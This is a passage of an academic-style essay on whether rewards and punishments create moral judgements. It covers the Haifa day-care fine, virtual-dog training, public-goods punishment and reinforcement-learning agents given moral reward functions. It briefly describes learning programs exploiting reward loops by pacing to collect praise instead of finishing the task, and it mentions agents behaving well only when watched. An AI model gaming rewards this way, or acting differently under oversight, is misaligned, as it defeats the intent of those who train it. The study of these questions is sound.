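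To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to give participants an evaluation they didn't already have. The experiment could use an invented organism that can turn blue or orange. Over several sessions, some participants earn money and praise whenever it turns blue, and others whenever it turns orange. Some are also told that one of the colours means the organism is in pain, while others are told nothing about what the colours mean. Participants then read dilemmas that end with the organism changing colour, and judge the acts of a stranger who earns nothing whichever colour it turns.

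If reward alone can create a moral evaluation, participants who know nothing about the organism's pain should come to call it wrong to turn the organism the unrewarded colour. They should still call it wrong after being told that the payments have stopped and that the laboratory permits either colour. If they only call it a pity or a waste of money, reward has given them a preference but not a moral judgement. Participants who know which colour means pain would probably judge by the pain and ignore the payments, but this would prove less, because a reward theorist could say that they had learned to care about pain over many years.

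Only research with young children could test that last claim. Rewarding children for cruelty would be unethical, but researchers could randomly assign some parents to praise kind acts more often and others to explain more often how a victim feels. They could then ask the children about an unfamiliar offence, such as Smetana's "dool". If praise is what matters, the children who were praised more should be better at recognising that dool is wrong when it makes someone cry and nobody has been told off for it.

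## Fines, payments and punishment as a message

It would be hard to separate the effects of praise and explanation in a trial, because children also learn something from praise. A girl whose father praises her for handing back a toy enjoys the praise and also learns what he thinks she should do with other people's toys. Similarly, a scolding or a fine penalises an act and may also reveal that somebody disapproves of it. If sanctions work only as incentives, a new fine should make the fined act less common, and withdrawing the fine should bring the act back. If people also read sanctions as statements about a norm, the effect of a fine depends on what they think it means.

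### A fine for late parents

The best-known fine that backfired was in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents came late to collect their children from ten private day-care centres over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when a parent was late, a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract didn't mention any penalty for lateness.

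After four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came ten or more minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was small but not trivial. The fine ended at the start of week 17, with a notice on each centre's board.

The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre per week, calculated from the weekly counts.

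| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (fine in force) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (fine in force) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents came late more than twice as often after a fine for lateness was introduced, and they didn't improve when it was removed. Lateness rose at all six centres with the fine. Under the simple learning rule, the fine should have lowered the value of coming late, so something else must have changed as well.

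Gneezy and Rustichini's famous explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a price. Before the fine, parents may have thought that the teacher who stayed late was doing them a favour, which it would be wrong to exploit. Once there was a fine, they could think of the extra time as a service and buy as much as they liked without feeling guilty. This doesn't explain why they were still late after the fine ended, when the teacher was doing them a favour again. To explain that, the researchers added another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

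They found some support in another experiment, in which they paid people 60 shekels to take part and asked them to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some participants also earned 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer, while others heard nothing about extra money. Those who earned 0.10 did worse than every other group, including those who earned nothing extra. A tiny payment apparently made people see the task as a badly paid job, when they would otherwise have felt they owed the experimenter some effort.

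### What the parents may have learned

Gneezy and Rustichini also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on norms. Suppose that half an hour of extra time is worth 15 shekels to a father. He thinks there is a 1% chance that an annoyed manager will expel his child, which would cost him 3,000 shekels. The expected cost of being late is therefore 30 shekels, so he comes on time. Then the manager introduces a fine of 10 shekels, and he concludes that she isn't the sort of person who expels children. Being late now costs him only the fine, which is less than the extra time is worth, so he comes late. When the fine ends, he keeps coming late because it costs him nothing and he still doesn't expect her to expel his child.

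On this account, the parents responded to incentives throughout, and the fine only changed their estimate of the worst penalty. The timing fits quite well. Late pick-ups averaged 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, fewer than before, then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. Gneezy and Rustichini think that parents were gradually testing how the managers would react. If the fine had simply relieved the parents of guilt, late pick-ups might have risen faster, though a single week's counts are weak evidence. The researchers also suggested that lateness could lead to more lateness, because a teacher already waiting for one child loses almost nothing by waiting for two. They concluded that they couldn't rule out either the explanation based on norms or the one based on information.

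Later evidence casts doubt on how general the effect is. For *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care study to online participants as a story and asked how they would behave. Participants expected to be late less often with a fine, and to return to their original behaviour when it ended. The price explanation predicts that a fine should change people's concern about how others would judge lateness socially or morally, but it didn't. However, people imagining a day-care centre have no real manager to test and no real work to finish, so the survey doesn't show that the Haifa result was a fluke. Gneezy and Rustichini also expected that a large enough fine would make parents punctual.

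Nobody asked the Haifa parents whether it was wrong to be late. If the information explanation is correct, a father could have thought being late was just as inconsiderate in week 16 as in week 1. If the price explanation is correct, his judgement probably did change, but he needn't have given up any norm. He may have believed all along that one shouldn't take advantage of a generous person, and stopped seeing the teacher's extra half hour as generosity. The fine would then have affected his judgement by changing what he thought he was doing, as the note reading "keep it" does in the wallet case.

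### Rewards that a dog could exploit

It is easier to find out what people mean by the rewards they give. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to walk home. Each dog started at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and its house was at the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden, which the dog had to avoid. After each step, the participant could respond on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

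A trainer who thinks of rewards as messages will naturally praise each right step and scold each wrong one. Suppose that praise counts as +0.5, a scolding as −0.5 and a treat at the house as +1. A dog that walks straight home takes three right steps and then enters the house, which earns it

0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5.

The dog could instead go up two tiles and right one, then turn down into the garden, go down again, and step left out of the garden to where it started. The trainer praises the first three steps, scolds the next two, and praises the last because leaving the garden is right. The dog earns

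0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The dog is now back at the start and can repeat the lap. Three laps earn it 3, which is more than it gets for going home, so a dog that wanted only to maximise its rewards would never go in. Even if the day ended after ten steps, it would do best to walk one lap and then go home, for a total of 3.5. The trainer can prevent this by rewarding only the last step, by praising less as the dog improves, or by increasing the punishment for each of the two steps in the garden to −1, which brings the total for a lap to zero.

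A learner that treats feedback as a message uses praise as evidence of what the trainer wants, so it has no reason to go back and collect more. Suppose it thinks at first that the trainer is equally likely to want "up" or "right", and that she praises 90% of correct steps and 10% of incorrect ones. It goes up and she praises it. The probability that she wants "up" rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and after a second praise to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A third would barely change the probability.

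In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop. Where a loop included scoldings, the researchers relied on the participant's opinion of whether a dog would enjoy it overall. About two-fifths of participants praised right steps and punished wrong ones, as in the example. A similar number rewarded the dog for stepping onto the path in either direction. These participants seem to have been marking the permitted tiles, but their dogs could have kept earning praise by walking back and forth.

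People became less generous with a dog that kept succeeding. After it had walked home perfectly for seven days in a row, the net reward for the six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero, although participants still rewarded each correct step. In the final experiments, people trained actual learning programs. All of the programs learned to stay on the path, but those that maximised reward often paced about collecting praise instead of going home. Ho and colleagues found no sign that participants cut their rewards when this happened. People were worse at training the programs that were better at maximising reward. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

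These results might only show that people are bad at designing incentives, a problem engineers also have when their machines exploit a reward. A trainer could intend each treat as an incentive and not notice the loop. Trainers persisted even while the dog visibly walked in circles, which counts against this explanation, but ten short sessions may not have been long enough to work out what was going wrong. Real dogs also get tired and bored, so trainers may have had little practice with learners that don't.

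Still, the loop shows how a child could respond perfectly to reward and miss the norm. If the father always praises his daughter for handing back a toy and hardly scolds her for grabbing it, she could grab it and hand it back all afternoon. Some toddlers do play like this, and few parents would think such a child had learned to respect other people's things.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it conveys the same message. *Punishment*, an abstract on similar experiments, reports that people in some situations prefer a punishment that leaves the offender no worse off. These findings concern people's expectations about punishment, which can be wrong, but they fit other research that Ho and colleagues discuss, in which people who took revenge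 were satisfied only if the offender showed that he understood the reason for it.

### Paying to punish, and punishing the generous

Economists study punishment with *public-goods games*, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each person gains more by holding back. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a version in which four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member. If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything, that person earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each.

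In one condition, players could then punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the punished player. If each of the three contributors spends two tokens on the free rider, he loses 18 and ends up with 26, which is less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. The contributors are left with 22 each. A selfish contributor would prefer to let the other two do the punishing.

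In 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that people punish free riders even when they have nothing to gain from it. The groups in their experiment changed after every round, so nobody could hope to profit from a free rider's later improvement, but people still paid to punish. Contributions were high when punishment was possible, and cooperation collapsed when it wasn't. Participants treated free riding as an offence, and Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger at free riders.

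Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, keeping the groups together for ten rounds. Punishing free riders was common in every city. In some cities, people also punished players who had contributed as much as the punisher or more, which the researchers called *antisocial punishment*. In several cities, people punished these players about as harshly as they punished free riders. The table shows the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in some of the cities.

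| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 cities, people contributed less where there was more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five of the cities, allowing punishment made no significant difference to contributions.

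Revenge probably explains much of this. Players didn't know who had punished them, but a low contributor could guess it was one of the generous players. The more punishment people received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they handed out in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players disliked do-gooders who made them look bad, wanted to come out ahead of everyone else, or punished anyone who deviated from what most people did. Their definition of antisocial punishment is rather broad, because it includes a player who gave 5 tokens and punished another who also gave 5. That player may have been trying to get everyone to contribute more. Even so, some of the people punished had given more than anybody else.

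These players were penalised for making everyone else better off, a real-life counterpart to the teacher jailed for teaching girls to read. A defender of the actual-sanction account might reply that some cities have a norm against outdoing others. But if revenge is the main motive, the punishers weren't enforcing a norm against generosity, and antisocial punishment was most severe in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. The comparison between countries rests on 16 groups of students, so it is only suggestive about the cause.

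Antisocial punishment also makes the message harder to read. In *Undoing harm*, Mott and Solomon note that earlier research mostly treated punishment as conveying a single message, such as that the act violated an important norm. A student in Boston who lost tokens could usually infer that she had contributed too little. A student in Muscat might have contributed too little or too much, or just been in a group with someone angry. In cities with more antisocial punishment, free riders raised their contributions less for each point of punishment they received. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that free riders there may have felt less ashamed, or may have expected to lose tokens whatever they did. The second explanation requires only an ordinary response to incentives, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

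### Whether praise works only because it is rewarding

A reductionist can answer that a message changes people's conduct only if they care about it, and that they care because praise is itself a reward and blame a punishment. If the girl with the toy didn't care what her father thought, she would learn from his praise what he wanted but have no reason to do it. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares the place of gravity in physics to the place in psychology of the tendency to repeat what is positive and avoid what is negative. Brain-imaging studies also show that praise and a good reputation activate some of the same areas as money. When researchers have let players send each other disapproval that costs nothing, free riders have contributed more afterwards, and the reductionist can say this is because disapproval hurts too.

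This is a good reply about motivation, but it doesn't explain how people work out what the message means. A tourist shouted at in a language he doesn't know may find it very unpleasant and still have no idea what he did wrong. What a listener takes praise to mean can also affect how rewarding it is. Ho and colleagues describe studies by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer, in which people took praise well from a teacher who didn't know their ability. When the teacher did know it, they took praise badly and criticism well, presumably because nobody praises a capable student for an easy success. The listener has to interpret the praise before it can be a reward or a punishment, so the reward can't explain the interpretation.

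Ho and colleagues make a similar distinction between how the brain represents a reward and how a person learns from it. Food is good or bad for a hungry animal regardless of anyone's intentions, but praise comes from someone with a view about what one should do. A learner has to infer that view first, and the brain may then store the result in much the same way as it stores the value of food. A reductionist could reply that children learned to interpret praise because correct interpretations led to rewards. That may be true, and it would explain why they are good at it, but they would still have learned other people's standards as well as the value of an act.

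However, a person can understand the message without making a moral judgement. The villager whose neighbours beat him for giving water to a traveller knows that they condemn what he did, but he may think they are wrong. If sanctions work as messages, they can teach people what others condemn. To judge for himself, the villager must also accept or reject that condemnation.

### The coin and the better task

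The clearest evidence that people can keep a judgement and act against it comes from the psychologist Daniel Batson. In experiments that he and his colleagues published from 1997, students assigned one task to themselves and another to a second participant whom they would never meet. One task offered raffle tickets for correct answers, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The second participant would believe that the tasks had been assigned by chance. In one version, the experimenters told students that most people thought it fairest to give both participants an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and supplied one.

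About half of the students flipped the coin. Roughly nine in ten of them then gave themselves the better task, about the same proportion as among those who didn't flip. If ten people flip a fair coin and abide by the result, the chance that at least nine of them win is about 1%. Yet the students who flipped rated their way of deciding as more moral than the others rated theirs.

Some may have privately decided that heads meant whatever suited them, so in a later version the researchers labelled the two sides of the coin. Most of those who flipped still came out ahead. The results were roughly even only when the students sat in front of a mirror. Batson concluded that many people want to appear fair, even to themselves, without making the sacrifice that fairness requires. Others may have intended to abide by the coin but given in to temptation when they lost. Either way, the students seem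 to have agreed about what was fair, and their behaviour depended on whether they could avoid looking too closely at themselves.

An experimenter who recorded only the assignments would have concluded that these students saw nothing wrong with taking the better task, while one who recorded only the coin flips would have thought they were careful to be fair. A change in behaviour after a fine is similarly ambiguous, because people may have changed their moral judgement, their expectations or only their willingness to act on that judgement.

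Conduct is better evidence of a judgement when it goes against a person's interests. A student who loses the coin flip and takes the dull task when nobody is watching probably does think it would be unfair to cheat. But people also pay for things they don't think right. The players in Muscat and Athens gave up their own tokens to punish generous people, and the payments don't show whether they thought those people had done wrong or merely wanted to get even. The researchers would have had to ask them, preferably after the game, when the answer could no longer affect their winnings. Asking the parents in Haifa whether lateness was wrong, both before and during the fine, could have shown whether they had come to think it acceptable or had only learned that it was cheap.

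## Artificial agents given a moral norm as a reward function

Engineers who build an artificial agent write its *reward function*, the rule that assigns a reward to each act in each situation, so they know what the agent can gain or lose by each act. The researchers in Haifa couldn't see what parents expected to gain or lose by coming late, so they had to guess what the fine had changed. If engineers write a moral norm as a reward function, they can check what the agent learns from it and what it misses.

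A designer can base a reward function on almost any moral theory, but the agent receives only a number. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that play repeated games for rewards derived from consequences, norms or virtues. For example, a designer could reward an agent for the total winnings of both players, or penalise it for cheating a partner who has just cooperated.

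### Cake or Death

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, gave an agent Stuart Armstrong's Cake or Death problem. The agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if the hidden state of its world is "cake", killing earns 3 if the state is "death", and anything else earns 0. The agent can ask a companion which act is ethical before doing either, and baking or killing ends the game.

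Suppose the agent thinks at first that the two states are equally likely. The expected rewards of its options are

bake at once: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

kill at once: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

ask, then do whichever act is ethical: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The best policy is to ask first, which Abel and colleagues considered sensible. But the agent asks only because it expects more reward that way, even after discounting for the delay. If it valued a reward one step later at less than three-quarters of an immediate one, it would kill without asking.

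The agent would also kill if it had nobody to ask. Let q be the probability that the state is "death". Killing has an expected reward of 3q and baking has 1 − q, so killing is better whenever q is above one-quarter. An agent that is 70% sure that baking is the ethical act would therefore kill, because 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 is more than 0.7. It does so only because the designers assigned 3 to one act and 1 to the other. More generally, *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* points out that an agent unsure which moral theory is right can weight each theory's rewards by its confidence in that theory and add them up only if the theories share a scale, and that it is often unclear how to create one.

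The agent learns from the companion's answer which act earns the reward, but not why. If the two labels were swapped, so that the act called "bake cake" killed three people, the program would run as before. The agent also couldn't infer from the answer whether it may bake a pie, or kill one person instead of three, because each of these acts would need its own entry in the reward function. The children who heard that "dool" made someone cry could judge an offence they had never encountered, because they knew what it did to the victim.

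The design does preserve one feature of moral judgement, that the agent can be mistaken. Abel and colleagues treat the "true" ethical reward function as a hidden fact about the world. In Armstrong's earlier version, the agent maximised a mixture of possible ethical functions that changed with its beliefs, so it could have a motive to avoid learning what was ethical. In Abel and colleagues' version, new evidence changes only what the agent believes about its objective, so ignorance doesn't make the objective easier to achieve.

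Still, the function is "true" only in the sense that the designers wrote it. Knoks and Slavkovik (*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, 2026) object that killing three people is the morally best act in one of the model's states. They compare the model to an agent that doesn't know whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or commit suicide, and so learns to ask first. Abel and colleagues could reply that "death" represents only a possibility that the agent hasn't yet ruled out. But the agent has no grounds of its own for ruling it out, such as the fact that the three people want to live.

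### Learning to deal fairly

The philosopher Julia Haas thinks learned values could support much more than this. In *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (2020), she argues that the principles of reinforcement learning can help explain human moral cognition, and that engineers can use the resulting psychology to design moral machines. Roughly, a machine would pass a moral Turing test if people couldn't tell its moral conduct or answers from a human's.

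Haas illustrates the proposal with a *gridworld*, a small simulated world of squares in which an agent moves and collects rewards. In her moral gridworld, the agent learns to trade off profit against fairness, as people do in the Ultimatum Game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything.

Her argument is attractive because engineers wouldn't have to define fairness in advance. If people learn through general-purpose valuation how much fairness matters compared with money, an artificial agent might learn it in a similar way. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI* says that if the evidence shows that the mind is evaluative in this sense, we can reconsider whether artificial agents could have moral cognition.

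An agent can learn to make fair offers without valuing fairness. Suppose the players are dividing 10, and the second player always accepts 5, accepts 3 in 60% of cases and accepts 1 in 10%. On average, the proposer earns 5 by offering 5, 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 by offering 3, and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 by offering 1. An agent rewarded only with money will learn to offer half. If the other player could no longer refuse, a model-based agent would keep everything. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) describes agents that learned about fairness by playing against a computer model of a human player. They too may have learned how the other player reacts rather than learned to value fairness.

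The designer can add a reward for fair dealing itself, and the agent may then make fair offers even to a player who can't refuse. But the designer has to decide which offers are fair and how much to reward them, so the agent learns to act on an evaluation that somebody else has already made. The same problem arose with the 13 dilemmas, where participants' own ratings supplied the rewards.

Haas and her colleagues at Google DeepMind later proposed a test of an agent's motives in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023). They built a world with two agents, one tall and one short. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat any of it. The short agent can reach only the shrubs, fails at 70% of its attempts to pick fruit, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't tell yellow fruit from red, so to help, it has to notice which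 fruit the short agent is trying to pick, then pick that fruit and drop it for the short agent to eat.

The researchers made the tall agent give up more food to help by putting a desert, where it finds nothing to eat, between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. Some of the deserts in the tests were wider than any in training. Widening the desert had less effect on agents whose reward function included the other agent's welfare than on more self-interested agents. Similarly, when cheating becomes safer, Kant's shopkeeper who is honest out of duty is less likely to start cheating than the one who is honest out of self-interest.

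It is less clear that this persistence shows the agent's reason for helping. Suppose the tall agent's reward is the fruit it eats plus w times the fruit the short agent eats. If a trip means the tall agent eats c fewer pieces and the short agent eats one more, the tall agent helps when w is greater than c. An agent with w = 0.5 stops helping once it has to give up more than half a piece per trip, while one with w = 2 continues until it has to give up two. The test therefore measures w, and a designer could make an agent just as persistent about carrying pebbles across the desert by setting a high enough reward for it.

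Mao and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by saying that a moral agent should also respond normally to costs when the behaviour is morally neutral, because an agent that ignores those costs too may just be stubborn. The agents they tested differed only in how they responded to the cost of helping. But the experimenters decide which behaviour is moral and which is neutral, and the test does not require the agent to draw that distinction. Mao and colleagues leave open whether the agents have anything like intentions.

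### A penalty large enough

Most artificial agents have a job to do besides behaving well. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) therefore give the agent two rewards, an *individual* reward for doing its job and an *ethical* reward for how it does it. In the ethical reward, the agent loses 1 each time it breaks a norm and gains at most 1 for a praiseworthy act. The designers multiply the ethical reward by a weight, add it to the individual reward, and let the agent maximise the total.

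Choosing the penalty's weight is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a delivery robot can take path A, which earns 10 but breaks a norm once, or path B, which earns 6 and breaks none. If each violation subtracts p, path A is worth 10 − p, so the robot chooses B whenever p is above 4. With a penalty of 3, it takes path A and ends up with 7, the most its reward function allows, because the extra reward for breaking the norm exceeds the penalty.

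Suppose that path A leads to a violation only one time in ten. Path A is then worth 10 − 0.1p, so the penalty has to exceed 40 before the robot chooses B. In general, the penalty must be greater than the extra reward the robot gains by taking the path, divided by the expected number of violations.

In a fixed finite setting, some penalty is always large enough, provided the agent can avoid violations altogether. The agent has only finitely many policies that pick one definite act in each situation, so a designer could in principle calculate the threshold for each policy that breaks the norm and set the penalty above the highest. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove a similar result for their full ethical reward, which also covers praiseworthy acts, and give an algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient weight.

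They illustrate it with a game in which an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or lose time by taking it to a bin. The individual reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for each step before that. The table shows the total rewards of the three policies that are best for at least one weight. The totals are small because the calculation discounts later rewards.

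| Policy | Individual reward | Ethical reward | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | Below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

With a weight of 7.1, taking the garbage to the bin is worth 0.59 + 7.1 × 0.24 = 2.294, and merely avoiding the other agent is worth 1.43 + 7.1 × 0.12 = 2.282. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent with this weight, and the small difference was enough for it to learn to use the bin.

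The necessary weight of 7 depends on both the norm and the individual rewards that tempt agents to break it in that particular world. If the designers doubled every individual reward, the necessary weight would rise to 14, although being hit with garbage would hurt exactly as much. The weight therefore doesn't measure how bad hitting someone is. Austin's view that a duty grows stronger with the size and likelihood of the penalty would be an odd way to read this design, because a larger penalty often means only that the individual rewards are larger.

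No finite penalty is large enough to prevent violations in every setting. If the penalty is a million and path A leads to a violation one time in a million, the expected penalty is 1, which is less than the 4 that the robot gains. The robot will also choose path A even when a violation is certain, if that path earns two million more than path B.

The case with the large reward is more damaging. When the chance of hurting someone is only one in a million, many people would think the robot may take path A, just as they think people may drive to work. But if the norm is "don't run people over for profit", a larger profit shouldn't make it acceptable.

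If the penalty were infinite, the slightest chance of a violation would outweigh every benefit, so the robot would never leave the warehouse. If staying there also carried some risk, both options would have an infinite expected penalty, and the robot couldn't rank them. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires a policy that never breaks the norm.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state the norm without using a weight. They define the best ethical policy as the one that does its job best among the policies that never break a norm and do as much praiseworthy good as possible. This definition applies however large the reward for the job is. The designers use it to calculate the weight on the ethical reward, and the agent receives only the sum of the job reward and the weighted ethical reward.

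### Several reasons in one number

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which moral terms can apply to the parts of such an agent. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what morality has in common with other domains that have standards, such as prudence. One family of terms includes "right" and "wrong", another includes "good" and "bad", and a third includes "fitting" and "justified". The fourth concerns reasons for and against an act. The table shows where they think each family applies.

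| | Right, wrong | Good, bad | Fitting, unfitting | Reason for, reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An act in a situation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward signal | No | Yes | No | Yes |

On this account, an act is good if its reward is positive and right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward overall. An act with a negative reward can therefore still be right, like a tedious detour that leads to something much better. A reward signal can't be right or wrong, because rewards come in degrees and rightness doesn't. This fits Malle's suggestion that people usually treat wrongness as yes-or-no.

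A reward could more plausibly represent a reason, since some reasons are stronger than others. But there are usually several reasons for and against an act, and they differ in kind. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and then sees a child drowning. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which helps to explain why the rescuer should apologise to the friend afterwards.

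To put this into a reward function, a designer might give the rescue +100 and the broken promise −5, for a total of 95. Another rescue that involved no promise might also be worth 95. An agent that receives only the totals can't tell these cases apart, although it owes somebody an apology in the first and not in the second. It can also explain why it saved the child only by reporting that the rescue had the higher total. Knoks and Slavkovik make the same complaint about agents trained on human feedback, which is the usual way to train language models on people's approval.

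In a 2026 design that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, Rodriguez-Soto and other researchers give the agent a separate reward function for each value and rank the values. The agent maximises the most important reward first and uses the next only to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum. No amount of the lower reward can then lead the agent to violate the higher value, so the designers don't need to calculate a penalty.

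However, the ranking is the same in every situation. If a child's welfare always comes before promises, the agent will break its promise to drive a friend to hospital so that a child can enjoy an ice cream. The design also counts the agent's own task as one of its ethical values and lets that task rank above some of the others. Knoks and Slavkovik object that such an agent would sometimes fail to do what is moral in order to complete its task.

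Knoks and Slavkovik's own table also leaves out the agent's reasons for acting. They say that a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly, while one who donates because most of the doctors have brown eyes does not. The act and the situation are the same for both donors. But when they apply "fitting" to an artificial agent, they say that choosing an act is fitting because it belongs to the best policy. By that standard, both donors do equally well. Distinguishing them requires knowing which facts led each donor to choose the act, and neither the act nor its reward contains that information.

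Knoks and Slavkovik also hold that moral terms apply only when there is a separate moral reward function. They discuss a program that researchers trained to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts by having it learn rewards from demonstrations. The program learned a reward of about −0.97 for eating a ghost, but its learned rewards mixed points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral or immoral.

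This can't be the ordinary sense of those words. If a delivery robot crushes a pedestrian's foot, people can say it did something bad without looking at its reward function. The table is better read as showing what is right or good *according to* a reward function that a designer has chosen. Read this way, it doesn't support reducing moral facts to reward, because the designer might have chosen badly.

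### A judge who gives reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that learns moral rules separately from rewards. In the paper's example, a robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them into the water.

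The robot learns to deliver the package through ordinary rewards. A separate part of the program contains rules that link facts to obligations, such as "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them". Before each step, this part determines which obligations apply and removes any options that conflict with them. The robot then chooses from the remaining options, even if a removed one would have earned more reward.

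Sometimes one person is drowning while another blocks the bridge, so the robot can't follow both rules. If it hasn't learned which rule has priority, it picks one at random. Suppose it waits and the person in the water drowns. A *moral judge*, who may be a person or another program, tells the robot that it should have rescued them because they were drowning. The robot adds this rule if it doesn't already have it and ranks it above the rule it followed, so next time it will go to the rescue.

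In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a working version of a robot that bases moral decisions on reasons. In her first experiments, the robot learned its rules and their priorities from a simulated judge and followed them. Dargasz uses ordinary reward learning to teach the robot how to reach a swimmer, which the rules don't cover.

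Whether the judge's feedback still counts as a reward or punishment depends on how broadly one uses those words. Skinner could call it a punishment because it makes the robot less likely to repeat what it did. By that definition, a road sign that shows a driver he has taken a wrong turn would also be a punishment. If every correction that works is a punishment, then "the robot learned from punishment" means little more than "the robot learned from its mistakes".

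In the narrower sense used in reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the agent tries to maximise, and the judge's feedback isn't a reward in that sense. If the judge had sent only a reward of −1, the robot would have assigned a lower value to waiting in that situation, but it wouldn't have known whether it should have rescued the swimmer, gone home or waited somewhere else. Several more people might have drowned while it found out. The robot can learn from the judge's actual report after one case and apply it wherever someone is drowning. It also doesn't try to keep the number of reports low, so it has no incentive to behave well only when the judge is watching.

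This makes the feedback more like the messages people seemed to be sending when they trained virtual dogs. The feedback includes the reason for the verdict, which the companion's answer in Cake or Death left out. The robot can also cite that reason, since it rescues someone because the fact "a person is drowning" triggers a rule.

But the robot has no way to assess whether the judge is right. If the judge told it to keep walking because someone was drowning, it would add that rule too. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish between explaining why an act is right, which one can do by citing a reason, and explaining why the cited fact is a reason at all, which takes a moral theory. The robot can give only the first explanation. Baum and colleagues claim only that its acts will be morally justified if it learns good reasons. A judge who shared a village's contempt for travellers of a certain caste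 would teach it to let them go thirsty.

The rules can also be too crude. Dargasz says that a robot is arguably reasoning soundly if it ranks rescue above not pushing people and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to reach a swimmer. Many people would disagree, particularly if the person it pushed then drowned. And if the robot can represent only the facts "someone is on the bridge" and "someone is drowning", it will follow the same priority with five people on the bridge as with one. A reward function could take the number of people into account. Dargasz discusses the neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem for reason-based agents.

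### Whether a reward learner can be responsible

The philosopher Chandra Sripada has asked whether an agent whose choices come from values it has learned through reward can be responsible for what it does. This is a different question from whether its acts do good or harm. Knoks and Slavkovik adopt a definition of a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil. A robot that leaves a swimmer to drown meets this definition, but most people would blame whoever built it or sent it out untrained.

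One argument is that such an agent could never be responsible. Many philosophers think that people are responsible for an act only if they can recognise reasons for and against it and act on them. The agent that takes garbage to the bin does so because that policy has the highest total reward. If someone explained to it that garbage hurts people, its conduct wouldn't change unless its rewards or its estimates of them changed. It seems to act only for the sake of reward, so the fact that somebody would get hurt is never its reason for acting.

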